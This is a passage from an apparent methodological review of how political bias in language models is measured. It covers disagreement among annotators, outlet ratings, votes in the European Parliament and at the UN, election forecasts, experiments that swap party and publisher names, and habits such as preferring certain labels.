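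Other differences between annotators seem to matter less than one might fear. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with thousands of annotators who had judged whether texts were toxic, offensive or polite, and looked for differences by gender, race and education. The estimated probabilities of a model agreeing with one group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the two toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

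This is reassuring about gender, race and education, but Brown and colleagues had no data on party. Party could well matter more when raters judge whether an article is fair to their own side. The credibility ratings above suggest that it does, since the experts' ranking of outlets correlated at 0.72 with the Democrats' ranking and at −0.47 with the Republicans'.

Researchers can avoid the question of where neutral ends by asking people to compare two texts. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score 23,228 arguments from the British debate programme *Question Time* between 0 (left) and 100 (right). To check these scores, they first asked people whether each of 1,000 arguments was political. Agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305. They then showed people pairs drawn from 100 clearly political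 arguments and asked which was more left-wing or, in a separate task, more right-wing. The rankings from the two tasks agreed well, with an alpha of 0.889.

The contrast exaggerates how much easier comparison is, because the low figure describes individual people, while the high one describes two rankings that each pool about 2,800 answers. All three people gave the same answer on only about a quarter of the pairs, although a third of the pairs were hard ones that the models had scored almost alike. Pooled comparisons are still a better reference than pooled labels for checking whether a model puts arguments in the right order. Individual models reached an alpha of 0.52 to 0.80 with the human ranking. But pooled comparisons cannot show whether a model's centre is in the right place, because nobody had to say where the centre was.

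(The abstract of Robinson and colleagues gives 0.578 as the agreement between humans and models. In the results, this is the agreement of the models with each other about which arguments are political, on the cases where they were confident. The median agreement between a model and the human majority on those cases is 0.424.)

### When models rate the outlets

In 2024, *LLMs left, right, and center* compared a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with MBFC on 5,877 news sites. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.89. On a seven-step scale from −3 to +3, GPT-4's ratings were on average 0.08 further left, equivalent to moving 8 sites in 100 one step to the left. This difference is tiny but unlikely to be chance, and it could come from GPT-4 or from MBFC.

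GPT-4 also declined to rate two-thirds of the sites, and it declined more often for sites that MBFC considered centrist. The ratings it did give therefore make the press look more polarised than MBFC's ratings do.

The size of a model's measured error can depend on which reference is used. GPT-4 placed *The Economist* centre-right, while human raters at MBFC placed it in the centre and those at AllSides and Ad Fontes placed it slightly to the left. GPT-4's label is therefore too far right by all three references, but the error is larger against AllSides and Ad Fontes than against MBFC.

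A language model has since supplied some of the ratings in a reference list. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) took political ratings for 951 British and American outlets from MBFC and another 307, about a quarter of the total, from GPT-4o. The author checked a tenth of the GPT-4o ratings, roughly 31 outlets, and found no conflicts with other raters. The only exceptions were some sports sites, which GPT-4o had rated as having no political bias. This was a reasonable way to study search results, but if someone later used the same list to test a model related to GPT-4o, any tendency the two models shared would count as accuracy.

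### What a disagreement consists of

POLITISKY24 is a dataset about users of the social network Bluesky and their stance on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in late 2024. Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *POLITISKY24*, checked the labels from DeepSeek-V3 against those of three human experts for 445 users. The model matched the experts on 81% of the 890 labels. The researchers then sorted the 167 disagreements by cause:

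- **Faulty reasoning (32.9%)**, especially about sarcasm.
- **Subjectivity (24.6%)**, where more than one reading was valid.
- **Missing context (21.0%)**, because the posts that the model received were not informative enough.
- **Other causes**, including evidence that the model overlooked and emoji codes that it didn't know.

The model received at most ten selected posts per user, while the experts could consult the user's posting history. As in BanglaBias, some "errors" reflect this difference in available information.

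One of the subjective cases is a user who hates Harris but plans to vote for her as the easier opponent. The model answered "favor" and the experts answered "neither", and both answers are defensible. Counting every subjective case as correct would raise the model's accuracy from 81% to 86%. No category covers mistakes by the experts, so the true accuracy could be above 86%.

Random errors inflate the counts of rare labels, which can look like a tendency to see users as further right than they are. The model labelled 29 users as supporters of Trump where the experts labelled 16, and 69 as opponents of Harris where the experts labelled 50. These are the rarest labels for each candidate, and a model with the same accuracy but purely random errors would have reported about 40 and 88. Rostami and colleagues found that the most common error was to label a user "favor" instead of "neither", typically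 when the user passed on good news about a candidate without endorsing it.

### Is an imperfect reference good enough?

The usual defence of flawed labels is that every model faces the same ones, so comparisons between models are still fair. For signed gaps this is exactly right. If two models label the same articles, the difference between their gaps is

(q₁ − p) − (q₂ − p) = q₁ − q₂

The true share p cancels out when we compare two models, so the choice of reference labels cannot change how much more often one model uses a label than the other does.

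In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) gave several older models the names of news outlets and compared the answers with those of MBFC, which rates outlets on 16 areas of American policy. Precision and recall imply that Llama 3 8B used "left" 2.4 times as often as MBFC did, while Llama 3 70B used it 0.86 times as often and Mistral 7B 0.85 times. Even if MBFC draws the line in the wrong place, that can't explain why the small Llama model called nearly three times as many outlets left-wing as the large one.

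The defence fails when the question is which model is closest to the truth. Suppose that a second model labels the 100 articles in the invented example exactly as annotator A does. The second model is then 100% accurate against A and 60% accurate against B, while the first is 80% accurate against both, so the ranking reverses. The second model uses "neutral" 20 percentage points less often than the first, but which of them is "less biased" depends entirely on which annotator supplies the reference labels. BTI has the same weakness, because the reference labels determine which articles go into each row of the confusion matrix.

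It also fails when the reference is closer to one model than to another for reasons unrelated to quality. A model has an advantage if it has memorised MBFC's ratings or helped to produce the reference. A model that recognises newspapers by their style also has an advantage when articles inherit their newspaper's label.

How often this matters in practice is uncertain. Wenzel Neves and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, which found that the choice of reference list had only a limited to modest effect on studies of fake-news sites. That finding may not carry over to political labels, because lists of fake-news sites mostly cover extreme cases, while political label tendencies mostly involve cases at the border of the centre.

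Reporting results against several references shows how much depends on that border. The model in the invented example has a gap of +20 against annotator A and −20 against annotator B, so the results would not support a claim that it favours "neutral". A gap with the same sign against labels from Democrats, Republicans and experts would be much harder to attribute to the choice of reference. Benchmark creators could make this comparison possible with little extra work by publishing each annotator's labels as well as the final ones. For BanglaBias, readers could then see whether a model chose "neutral" more often than both annotators did, or only more often than it appears in the final labels, after the third annotator had considered who published the article.

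Using several references helps less if they share an assumption. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, the company's ratings reflect the average view of Americans, and MBFC also designed its scale mainly for American politics. A model could be left of centre on both scales and still be in the middle of German politics.

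## Votes, elections and surveys as the reference

When a parliament records a vote, it publishes whether each member voted for or against the motion, so no annotator has to judge what counts as neutral. Election results and surveys likewise record what people did or said. Researchers who use these records avoid most of the disputes over how to label articles, but they still have to decide what it means when a model's output differs from the record.

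Whether a model is wrong when its answer differs from a voting record depends on the task. If a researcher asks the model how a politician voted, the question has a correct answer, and an answer that differs from the record is an error. If the researcher asks the model to cast its own vote, no answer is wrong, and a vote that differs from a party's record is only a disagreement with that party. The two tasks can use the same motions and almost the same prompt, and researchers report the results of both as "bias".

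### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, introduced EuroParlVote, which matches about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament with the speakers' votes. They gave five models the topic of a debate and one speech, and asked each model to vote as the speaker. They left out abstentions and tested the models on equal numbers of votes for and against. The table gives accuracy for each political group when the prompt did not name the group.

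| Group | Llama-3.2-3B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 47% | 66% | 70% | 68% | 75% |
| Greens (left) | 61% | 62% | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 89% | 74% | 80% | 76% | 88% |
| Renew Europe (centre) | 86% | 86% | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 81% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 83% |
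| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 54% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 60% | 72% | 79% | 80% | 86% |

Yang and colleagues describe this as a left-centrist bias, because the models did best on the centre and centre-left groups. Yet every model except Llama was more accurate for both right-wing groups than for either of the two furthest-left groups. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-right speeches are easier to predict because they are more uniform and direct.

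A simpler explanation is that some groups vote "against" far more often than others. Llama's published scores imply that it answered "for" about 79% of the time, although only half the votes were "for". A model that answers "for" this often will score well on groups that usually vote "for" and badly on groups that usually vote "against", whatever its political leaning.

The far right's votes were also very one-sided. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the speech and predicts each group's most common vote in the training data. The rule's published scores are consistent with it answering "against" for Identity and Democracy, the far-right group, and "for" for every other group, if Identity and Democracy voted against about 258 times out of 280. Always answering "against" would then be right for 92% of the group's votes, more than GPT-4o's 86%. GPT-4o's high score on the far right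 is therefore poor evidence that it understands far-right speeches especially well.

Votes in the parliament itself are also rarely split evenly between for and against. In the training data, which keep the natural mix, 88% of the votes were "for". At the error rates from the balanced test, Llama would predict "for" in about 92% of these votes and GPT-4o in about 81%. GPT-4o predicts single votes much better, but its total would be further from the actual share.

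Many of the errors have no obvious political direction. In a debate about a proposal to repeal a ban on female genital mutilation, one member condemned the repeal and supported the parliament's resolution. GPT-4o predicted that the member would vote against, because it treated the vote as being on the repeal itself. In other cases it treated a harsh tone as opposition, or missed the irony in a remark that the European Commission never makes mistakes.

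Voting records also reflect party discipline. On average, 95% of a group's members voted the same way, so a vote is often better evidence of the group's line than of the member's own opinion. If a member criticises a proposal but votes for it with the group, a model that predicted a vote against it from the speech will be marked wrong. Predicting that each member follows the group's majority on that vote gives 88% accuracy, only four percentage points above GPT-4o's overall score.

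Models may also have memorised the results in public records. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches from the prompt, Llama and GPT-4o fell to 50% accuracy and answered "for" almost every time, so they could not predict the votes from the topic alone. But this test cannot rule out that the models matched well-known speeches to memorised votes, because the only clue to the speaker's identity in the shortened prompt was gender.

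### Asking the model to vote

In January 2026, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* reported how models voted on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. The researchers instructed the models to answer only with a vote for or against, with abstention also allowed for Spain. They removed each motion's preamble, which often contains persuasive language, and kept only the part that proposes an action. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with NorskGPT for Norway and Aguila-7B for Spain. All were well behind the best models available when the study came out.

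| Parliament | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

The researchers also placed the models on a map of party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and culture. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. On scales where 10 is furthest right or most traditional, the models scored between 4 and 6 on economics for the Netherlands and around 5 to 6 on culture, where the progressive parties score about 1 or 2. The researchers describe the models as culturally progressive in all three countries, but on their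 own map the Dutch results are moderate.

A habit of answering "for" could produce some of the agreement with the left. If a left-wing party votes for 70 of 100 motions and a right-wing party for 40, a model that always answers "for" will agree with the first party 70% of the time and with the second 40%, so it will look left-wing regardless of the motions' content. The researchers reworded the Dutch and Norwegian prompts in five ways, including reversing the two options, and the overall pattern hardly changed. This makes a habit of choosing the first option an unlikely explanation, but a model that tends to agree would do so under all five wordings. Asking about the opposite of each motion would be a better test of that tendency.

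A model that disagrees with a party's votes does not always disagree with its views. A governing party may vote against a motion it likes because of a coalition agreement, which does not bind the model. The Spanish data also reduce more than 270,000 individual votes to each party's majority position, which removes any dissent within the party.

The same researchers then told the model which party had proposed the motion. They attributed every motion to each party in turn and left the text alone. Their Entity Bias Index is the average change in the model's votes:

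EBI = 100 × (votes for with the party named − votes for with no party named) / number of motions

An index of −10 would mean that naming the party reduced the number of "for" votes by a net 10% of motions. Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, such as the Dutch Party for Freedom, the Norwegian Progress Party or Vox. The drop was large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Llama-2-7B, however, often became more supportive whichever party the prompt named, and Mistral-7B became less supportive of nearly all the Norwegian parties. NorskGPT became more supportive of Socialist Left but less supportive of both the far-left Red and the Conservatives.

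The difference in support for the same motion under different parties' names is stronger evidence of a political preference than the agreement scores, because neither the motion's content nor a general habit of agreeing can explain it. It still isn't conclusive, because a party's name also helps show what a vaguely worded motion is for. A model might reasonably read "review the asylum rules" differently when it comes from an anti-immigration party.

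### Votes at the United Nations

Zhang and colleagues had their four models vote on 5,602 roll calls in the United Nations General Assembly from 1946 to 2012. The prompt told the model to act as a country's representative without naming the country. The answers therefore cannot be checked against any voting record, even though the prompt reads like a prediction task.

The researchers compared the answers with the votes of 200 delegations and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa avoids the problem in the invented parliament, since a model that always votes yes has a kappa of zero with every delegation. Gemini-2.5-flash matched about 78% of the delegates' votes, but its kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.35 even with the delegations it agreed with most. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on roughly two-thirds of the votes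 or more.

All four models agreed most with delegations from Latin America and from western and central Africa. Gemini's agreement with the United States ranked 181st out of 200, and it tended to agree with China, North Korea and Vietnam. The other three agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China and North Korea, GPT-4o-mini most of all.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini is the best of the four models at simulating UN voting, but the models were not given a country to simulate, so Gemini's higher average agreement only means that it voted more like a typical delegation. Its agreement with China may have the same cause, because China often votes with the majority of developing countries. The ranking of delegations also compares scores from different periods. East Germany, with which all the models disagreed, was a member only from 1973 to 1990, so its score is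 based on a different set of resolutions from the United States' score. The differences between the four models are more reliable because all four voted on the same resolutions.

### Predicting elections

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) give an example of a memorised result in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*. They asked a model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each American state, and used the probabilities it gave to the possible numbers as its forecast. For the 2020 election, the average error was 0.45 percentage points for Joe Biden and 0.44 for Donald Trump. Real forecasts are never that accurate across all the states. The results were in the training data, so this was a test of memory, and the small error does not show how the model would treat an election it had not seen.

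Bradshaw and colleagues published their 2024 forecast the day before the vote, giving Kamala Harris 303 electoral votes and Trump 235. Trump won by 312 to 226. They saw signs of a Democratic lean, because the model favoured Democrats in swing states but not in safe Republican ones. It also favoured Democrats in most of the hypothetical contests they tried.

The 2024 forecast is weak evidence of a lean. It gave Harris 303 electoral votes, exactly the number she would have received by winning every state Biden won in 2020, under the allocation that followed the 2020 census. The model may have repeated the 2020 result. The forecast also gave Harris a 95% chance of winning, but that figure was calculated as if the states were independent. Errors in similar states usually go in the same direction, so the true uncertainty was much larger.

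Bradshaw and colleagues had first tried a different method, in which the model played individual voters. The prompt told it to be a random member of a group, such as rural Christians in Pennsylvania, and explicitly not the group's average. It still nearly always chose the candidate that most of the group supports. If 60% of a group votes Republican, close to 100% of the simulated votes will be Republican.

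### Invented people and the choice of target

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write 200-word descriptions of people. The prompt gave a name or a group, such as "a Hispanic man", and asked the model to describe the person's politics as liberal, neutral or conservative. The table shows the share of these invented people that each model described as liberal.

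| Model | Men's names | Women's names | Names typical of baby boomers | Prompt says "baby boomer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 90% | 70% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.8% | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 71% | 95% | 86% | 16% |

GPT-4o-mini chose "liberal" for 999 of its 1,000 people with common men's and women's names. "Liberal" was the first option in the prompt, which may have contributed, but a habit of choosing the first option cannot explain the last column. Llama chose "liberal" for nearly everyone with a baby boomer's name, but "conservative" for everyone when the prompt named the generation.

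The sampling settings also exaggerate how often the models choose the most likely label. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which favour likely words and discard the least likely ones. In a choice between two labels, a model that gives "liberal" a probability of 85% will output it every time with these settings. The results therefore show which politics the models assign by default but overstate how strong the default is.

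The paper's reference is the American population, as measured by surveys. Its effect sizes imply that the reference for men was about 26% liberal, 42% neutral and 28% conservative. These look like the shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and one of the paper's sources is a Pew report on party affiliation. But independents are not necessarily neutral, and many Democrats do not call themselves liberal. The main finding would hold with other survey figures, because no American survey would put liberals near 100%. The exact gap depends on which figures are used, and it would also change if the reference were another country.

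A further question is whether a model should match the population at all. Wang and colleagues use two standards, which are whether a model gives all groups (invented men and women, for example) the same mix of politics, and whether each group's mix matches the surveys. When the prompts named the groups, GPT-4o-mini made almost everyone liberal, so it had by far the smallest differences between groups, with a score of 0.04 against 0.42 for Command R+. But 89% of its political shares differed significantly from the surveys, compared with 69% for Command R+.

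Wang and colleagues present their comparison with the surveys as a description, not a target, because real distributions can reflect social inequalities. The right target depends on the use. Someone simulating an opinion poll needs the real shares, including the real differences between groups. Someone creating characters to test a website may prefer equal numbers of liberals, neutrals and conservatives, even though that would misrepresent the population. Researchers can use a survey to measure how far a model is from the real shares, but not to choose between the two targets.

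### Exaggerated differences between parties

Models can also get the distance between two groups wrong. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Most use a scale from 1, the most left-wing answer, to 7, the most right-wing. People who identify with a party had placed themselves on the scale, and respondents had also placed the two parties. The researchers asked six models to place the parties. The table gives some of the averages for GPT-3.5, with Democrats first and Republicans second.

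| Question | Partisans' own positions | Where people place the parties | Where GPT-3.5 places the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | 3.5 and 5.1 | 3.0 and 5.2 | 2.4 and 6.0 |
| Public or private health insurance | 3.1 and 4.9 | 2.9 and 5.1 | 2.3 and 6.9 |
| Government aid to Black Americans | 3.8 and 5.1 | 3.2 and 4.5 | 1.8 and 6.6 |
| Defence spending | 3.7 and 4.7 | 3.6 and 5.1 | 4.1 and 6.7 |

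People exaggerate the differences between the parties somewhat, and GPT-3.5 exaggerates them much more. On aid to Black Americans, partisans are 1.3 points apart and GPT-3.5 puts the parties 4.9 points apart. The other models mostly do the same, but Llama-2-70B gives both parties a 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, where partisans differ by half a point.

Jeoung and colleagues explain this with the representativeness heuristic, a habit that psychologists have found in people. Someone who relies on it describes a group by what sets it apart from another group, even if most members are not like that. The researchers measure the exaggeration with a number γ (gamma):

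predicted Republican mean = true Republican mean + γ × (true Republican mean − true Democratic mean)

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a γ of 1 means the model places Republicans too far right by the whole true distance between the parties. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. These averages are unstable because γ is the error divided by the true distance, which is only 0.3 points on women's rights.

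An average over both parties can hide the exaggeration because the two errors have opposite signs. If e_D is the error for Democrats and e_R the error for Republicans, two numbers describe the result:

shift = (e_D + e_R) / 2

stretch = e_R − e_D

In one of the study's checks, GPT-4 placed Democrats 1.46 points too far left and Republicans 0.46 points too far right, a shift of −0.50 and a stretch of 1.92. For GPT-3.5, averaged over the nine questions with a seven-point scale, the shift is +0.26 and the stretch is 2.57. Looking only at the shift would suggest that GPT-4 leans left and GPT-3.5 slightly right, and would miss the much larger error they share, which is exaggerating the distance between the parties. Opposite errors cancel in label totals as they do in the shift.

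Some of the apparent exaggeration may not be an error. The models were asked about the parties, but the reference is how ordinary partisans described themselves, and a party's leaders and programme can be further from the centre than its voters. Survey respondents' placements of the parties are a fairer comparison, and most of the models exaggerate more than those respondents do. But the placements come from decades of surveys up to 2020, during which the parties moved apart, and the prompts did not mention a year. A model that described the parties of the 2020s correctly would therefore appear to exaggerate. Comparing the models only with respondents from the most recent survey would remove most of this problem.

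## Experiments that change the name, the source or the prompt

Every comparison so far has been between a model's labels and something people produced, such as an outlet rating, an annotator's choice or a recorded vote. Researchers can also give a model two versions of each text that differ in one element, such as a politician's name, and count how often the label changes. The parliamentary study did this by putting different parties' names on the same motion.

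The errors in a confusion matrix could be uneven because the left-wing articles in a collection may be milder or harder to read than the right-wing ones. An experiment that changes only the name avoids this problem because the rest of the text stays the same. It also doesn't need reference labels, and neither does a comparison of two models' labels for the same articles.

Under the threshold model, a label that changes with the name is still ambiguous. The name may have changed how the language model reads the sentence, or how much evidence it needs before it answers "negative".

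### 1,319 politicians in the same 450 sentences

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked models whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person it named. They took 450 sentences from European news, 150 for each of these sentiments, and kept only those in which one name could replace another without making the sentence false. For example, they rejected a sentence about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with the German Social Democrats because a foreign politician could not hold such talks.

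The researchers chose 1,319 politicians to balance countries and eight political alignments, and inserted each name into every sentence. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 labelled the resulting sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing nearly 25 million labels.

The researchers measured how much the labels varied with entropy. If p_ik is the share of names for which sentence i gets label k, then

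H_i = −Σ p_ik log₂ p_ik

and the inconsistency score is the average of H_i over the 450 sentences. A sentence that gets the same label for every name has an entropy of 0. If 90% of the names get "neutral" and 10% get "negative", the entropy is 0.47, and an even split between three labels gives the maximum of 1.58.

No model had an inconsistency score of zero in any language, but the score doesn't show which politicians a model favours. It would be the same whether the 10% with negative labels were all far-right politicians, all women or a random mixture. A model that always answered "neutral" would score zero, so Elbouanani and colleagues plot inconsistency together with accuracy.

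They averaged the labels for each political alignment. The models gave more positive labels to left, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative ones to right and far-right politicians. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages. They were also larger in bigger models, which might have been expected to rely more on the sentence and less on the name. For instance, Llama 3-70B showed a clear penalty for far-right politicians in Arabic, but Llama 3-8B did not.

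Individual scores, on a scale from −1 to +1, included −0.81 for Adolf Hitler, −0.34 for Joseph Stalin, −0.28 for Marine Le Pen, −0.23 for Donald Trump and +0.13 for John F. Kennedy. The significance tests compare ranks, so Hitler's extreme score counts no more than any other low score and does not explain the result for the far right.

The published tests for GPT-4o-mini have identical values for English and Chinese in every cell, so one set must be a copying error. Whichever language the values belong to, far-right politicians scored better than right-wing ones (p = 0.0006), so not every model follows the general order. The prompt contained nine worked examples, including one negative sentence about Le Pen and three sentences about Merkel, two negative and one positive. These examples may have strengthened the penalty for the right.

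As a control, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician that matched the politician's gender, birth year and country. With these names, the differences between political alignments mostly disappeared, inconsistency fell and accuracy usually rose slightly. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the models associate with particular politicians, not from the gender or nationality a name suggests.

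Some of it remained, with women's names averaging +0.03, men's averaging −0.01, and three Vladimirs and two Borises among the ten lowest-scoring names. Gender can explain very little of the original pattern, because the far-right group is 90% male and the whole set 75% male, a difference that would lower the far right's average by only about 0.006. The control is imperfect because one supposedly fictional name, Boris Gromov, belongs to a real Russian general who became a regional governor.

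### When knowledge of a politician counts as bias

Elbouanani and colleagues hold that a reliable classifier should give a sentence the same label no matter who it names. This is convincing for their example of someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which is favourable whoever it describes, but less so for sentences whose wording leaves room for interpretation.

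Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used more ambiguous material in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They repeated a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive, neutral or negative about immigration. One statement reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and the experimenters could add a party's name after "We". Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B every statement with each of four party names and with none. The table shows the change in the models' labels, in percentage points, compared with no party name.

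| Party name added | Called positive | Called negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller effect, also towards "negative".

As with the parliamentary motions, these shifts could reflect sensible use of knowledge. A careful reader would combine the party's record with the text:

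odds of "positive" = odds for that party's statements in general × strength of the evidence in the text

Suppose 60% of one party's statements on immigration are positive, compared with 10% of another's. If a statement's wording is four times as likely in a positive statement as in a negative one, a reader should give it an 86% chance of being positive if it comes from the first party and 31% if it comes from the second. If the wording is 200 times as likely, the chances are 99.7% and 96%. Knowing the party therefore justifies a large change in the estimate when a statement is ambiguous, but almost no change when it is clear.

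The Austrian results roughly fit this. Vallejo Vera and Driggers's regression estimates the effect of the Greens' name at 46 points for a hypothetical statement of exactly average tone. Over all 200 statements, the effect is only 13.9 points, which suggests that the name rarely changed the label of a clearly worded statement.

The difference between these figures also weakens their conclusion that party names affect models more than people. They base it on the Greens' name, which raised positive labels by 46 points for models and 22 for human coders, but both numbers are for a statement of average tone. Over the whole set, the effect on people could be as large as the models' 13.9 points. The Social Democrats' name provides better evidence of a difference, because it affected the models but had no measurable effect on the coders.

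Even accurate knowledge of the parties can ruin a measurement, however. Someone who labels manifestos to find out which parties favour immigration needs the labels to reflect the text. If the model bases them on the parties' reputations instead, the results only reproduce those reputations. The Austrian manifestos span 1986 to 2013, and a party that softened its position during those years could still get the labels that fit its reputation. This isn't a problem for a reader who only wants to know what one vague sentence probably means.

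### Telling the model who published it

Publishers' names have a similar effect. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) had GPT-4o label YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, once from their titles alone and once with the channels' names added. The reference labels came from the politics of the Twitter users who shared the videos.

GPT-4o changed its label for a video titled "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office" from liberal to conservative when it was given the name of the channel, Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. For political videos from news channels, adding the channel's name raised the share of liberal videos that GPT-4o labelled correctly from 54% to 70%, and the share of conservative ones from 67% to 74%. The name had less effect for influencers and other channels outside the news, probably because GPT-4o had learned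 less about them.

The most revealing result comes from 408 news-channel videos that a separate classifier had marked as non-political. Readers can calculate the predicted shares from the error rates in the paper.

| | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, title only | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, title and channel | 25% | 57% | 18% |

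GPT-4o appears to collapse towards the centre when it is given only the video titles. Most of the surplus neutral labels disappear when it is given the channel for the same videos. This supports the explanation that centre collapse in other studies comes partly from the reference labels.

GPT-4o can match the reference labels more closely without judging the videos better. Being broadcast by CNN doesn't make a neutral video, such as a weather report, liberal. But among videos with the reference label neutral, the share that GPT-4o called liberal rose from 5% to 14%.

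Haroon and colleagues also tested news articles with labels from AllSides. GPT-4o was right for 50% of them when it saw only the headline, 88% when it saw only the outlet, and 74% when it saw both. Adding the headline to the outlet made the model less accurate, which is further evidence that most of these articles inherited their outlet's rating.

The experiment compares the true source with no source, so it can't show how GPT-4o would label a CNN video attributed to Newsmax. Germani and Spitale (2025) came closer to testing such a swap in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. They had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, and changed who had supposedly written them. Even the author's nationality could shift the assessment, according to the University of Zurich's account of the work.

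In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues studied which news articles models cite when they answer political questions. They found that the outlet mattered more to the choice than the content did.

### Political side and dataset

Politics is difficult to separate from a text's other properties without a controlled change. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) had GPT-3.5 and seven open models label texts as for, against or neutral towards a target. The texts were news articles, tweets about topics such as abortion and climate change, and tweets about candidates in the 2016 American election. They sorted the stances into left-leaning, such as support for Hillary Clinton, and right-leaning, such as support for Donald Trump, and compared the models' F1 scores on the two groups.

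The models' performance differed significantly between the two sides' stances in all three datasets. When the prompt named the target, the average gap in F1 was about 0.07 for the news articles, 0.2 for the election tweets and 0.3 for the topic tweets. The models did better on one side's stances in the topic tweets and on the other side's in the election tweets, though the paper's text and table contradict each other about which side was which. A model with a fixed political preference should do better on the same side in both collections of American tweets.

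Ng and colleagues found no significant difference between any two models or any two prompts, and they conclude that the data are the main source of the gap. Their result is only limited evidence that the models perform alike, because each model had only 12 scores, one for each combination of dataset and prompt, and scores from datasets with opposite gaps partly cancelled out. Asking a model to consider the text's political bias before choosing a label did not close the gap. On news articles, the average F1 was 0.34 with this prompt, compared with 0.49 with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

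The design of the topic tweets suggests a non-political cause, because every left-leaning stance is labelled "for" and every right-leaning stance is labelled "against". A tendency to answer "against" would therefore favour the right-leaning stances, just as a tendency to answer "for" can favour some parties in tests on parliamentary votes. Angry wording could have the same effect. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that a text's positive or negative sentiment influenced models' stance labels, and that the labels were uneven for targets such as Trump, Clinton and abortion.

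In their one controlled change, Ng and colleagues varied how the prompt named a candidate. Replacing "Donald Trump" with "Republican Candidate Donald Trump" hardly affected F1, presumably because the models already associated Trump with the party. Using only the party or only the surname lowered F1 slightly. Longer additions can do more harm. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, Nguyen and Kim gave eight models material about the target from Wikipedia or a web search, and in most cases the models' stance labels became less accurate.

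### Labels that a model prefers for other reasons

A preference for the word "against" is one of several habits that can look political. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) described three others in GPT-3, a model from 2020. When a prompt contained worked examples, GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label and the label of the last example. In one test, the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by a negative one, and GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured answers that were common in its training text. "Right" is a very common word because it also means "correct", so a model could prefer it for reasons unrelated to conservatism.

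*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that how often a model chooses a label also depends on the number of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, in the label's name. This could affect results when a label set mixes "neutral" with longer names such as "government-critical". Letters are not a safe replacement for names, because models can prefer particular letters too. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes work by Zheng and colleagues that traced uneven answers to multiple-choice questions to such a preference.

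Researchers have three simple ways to detect such habits.

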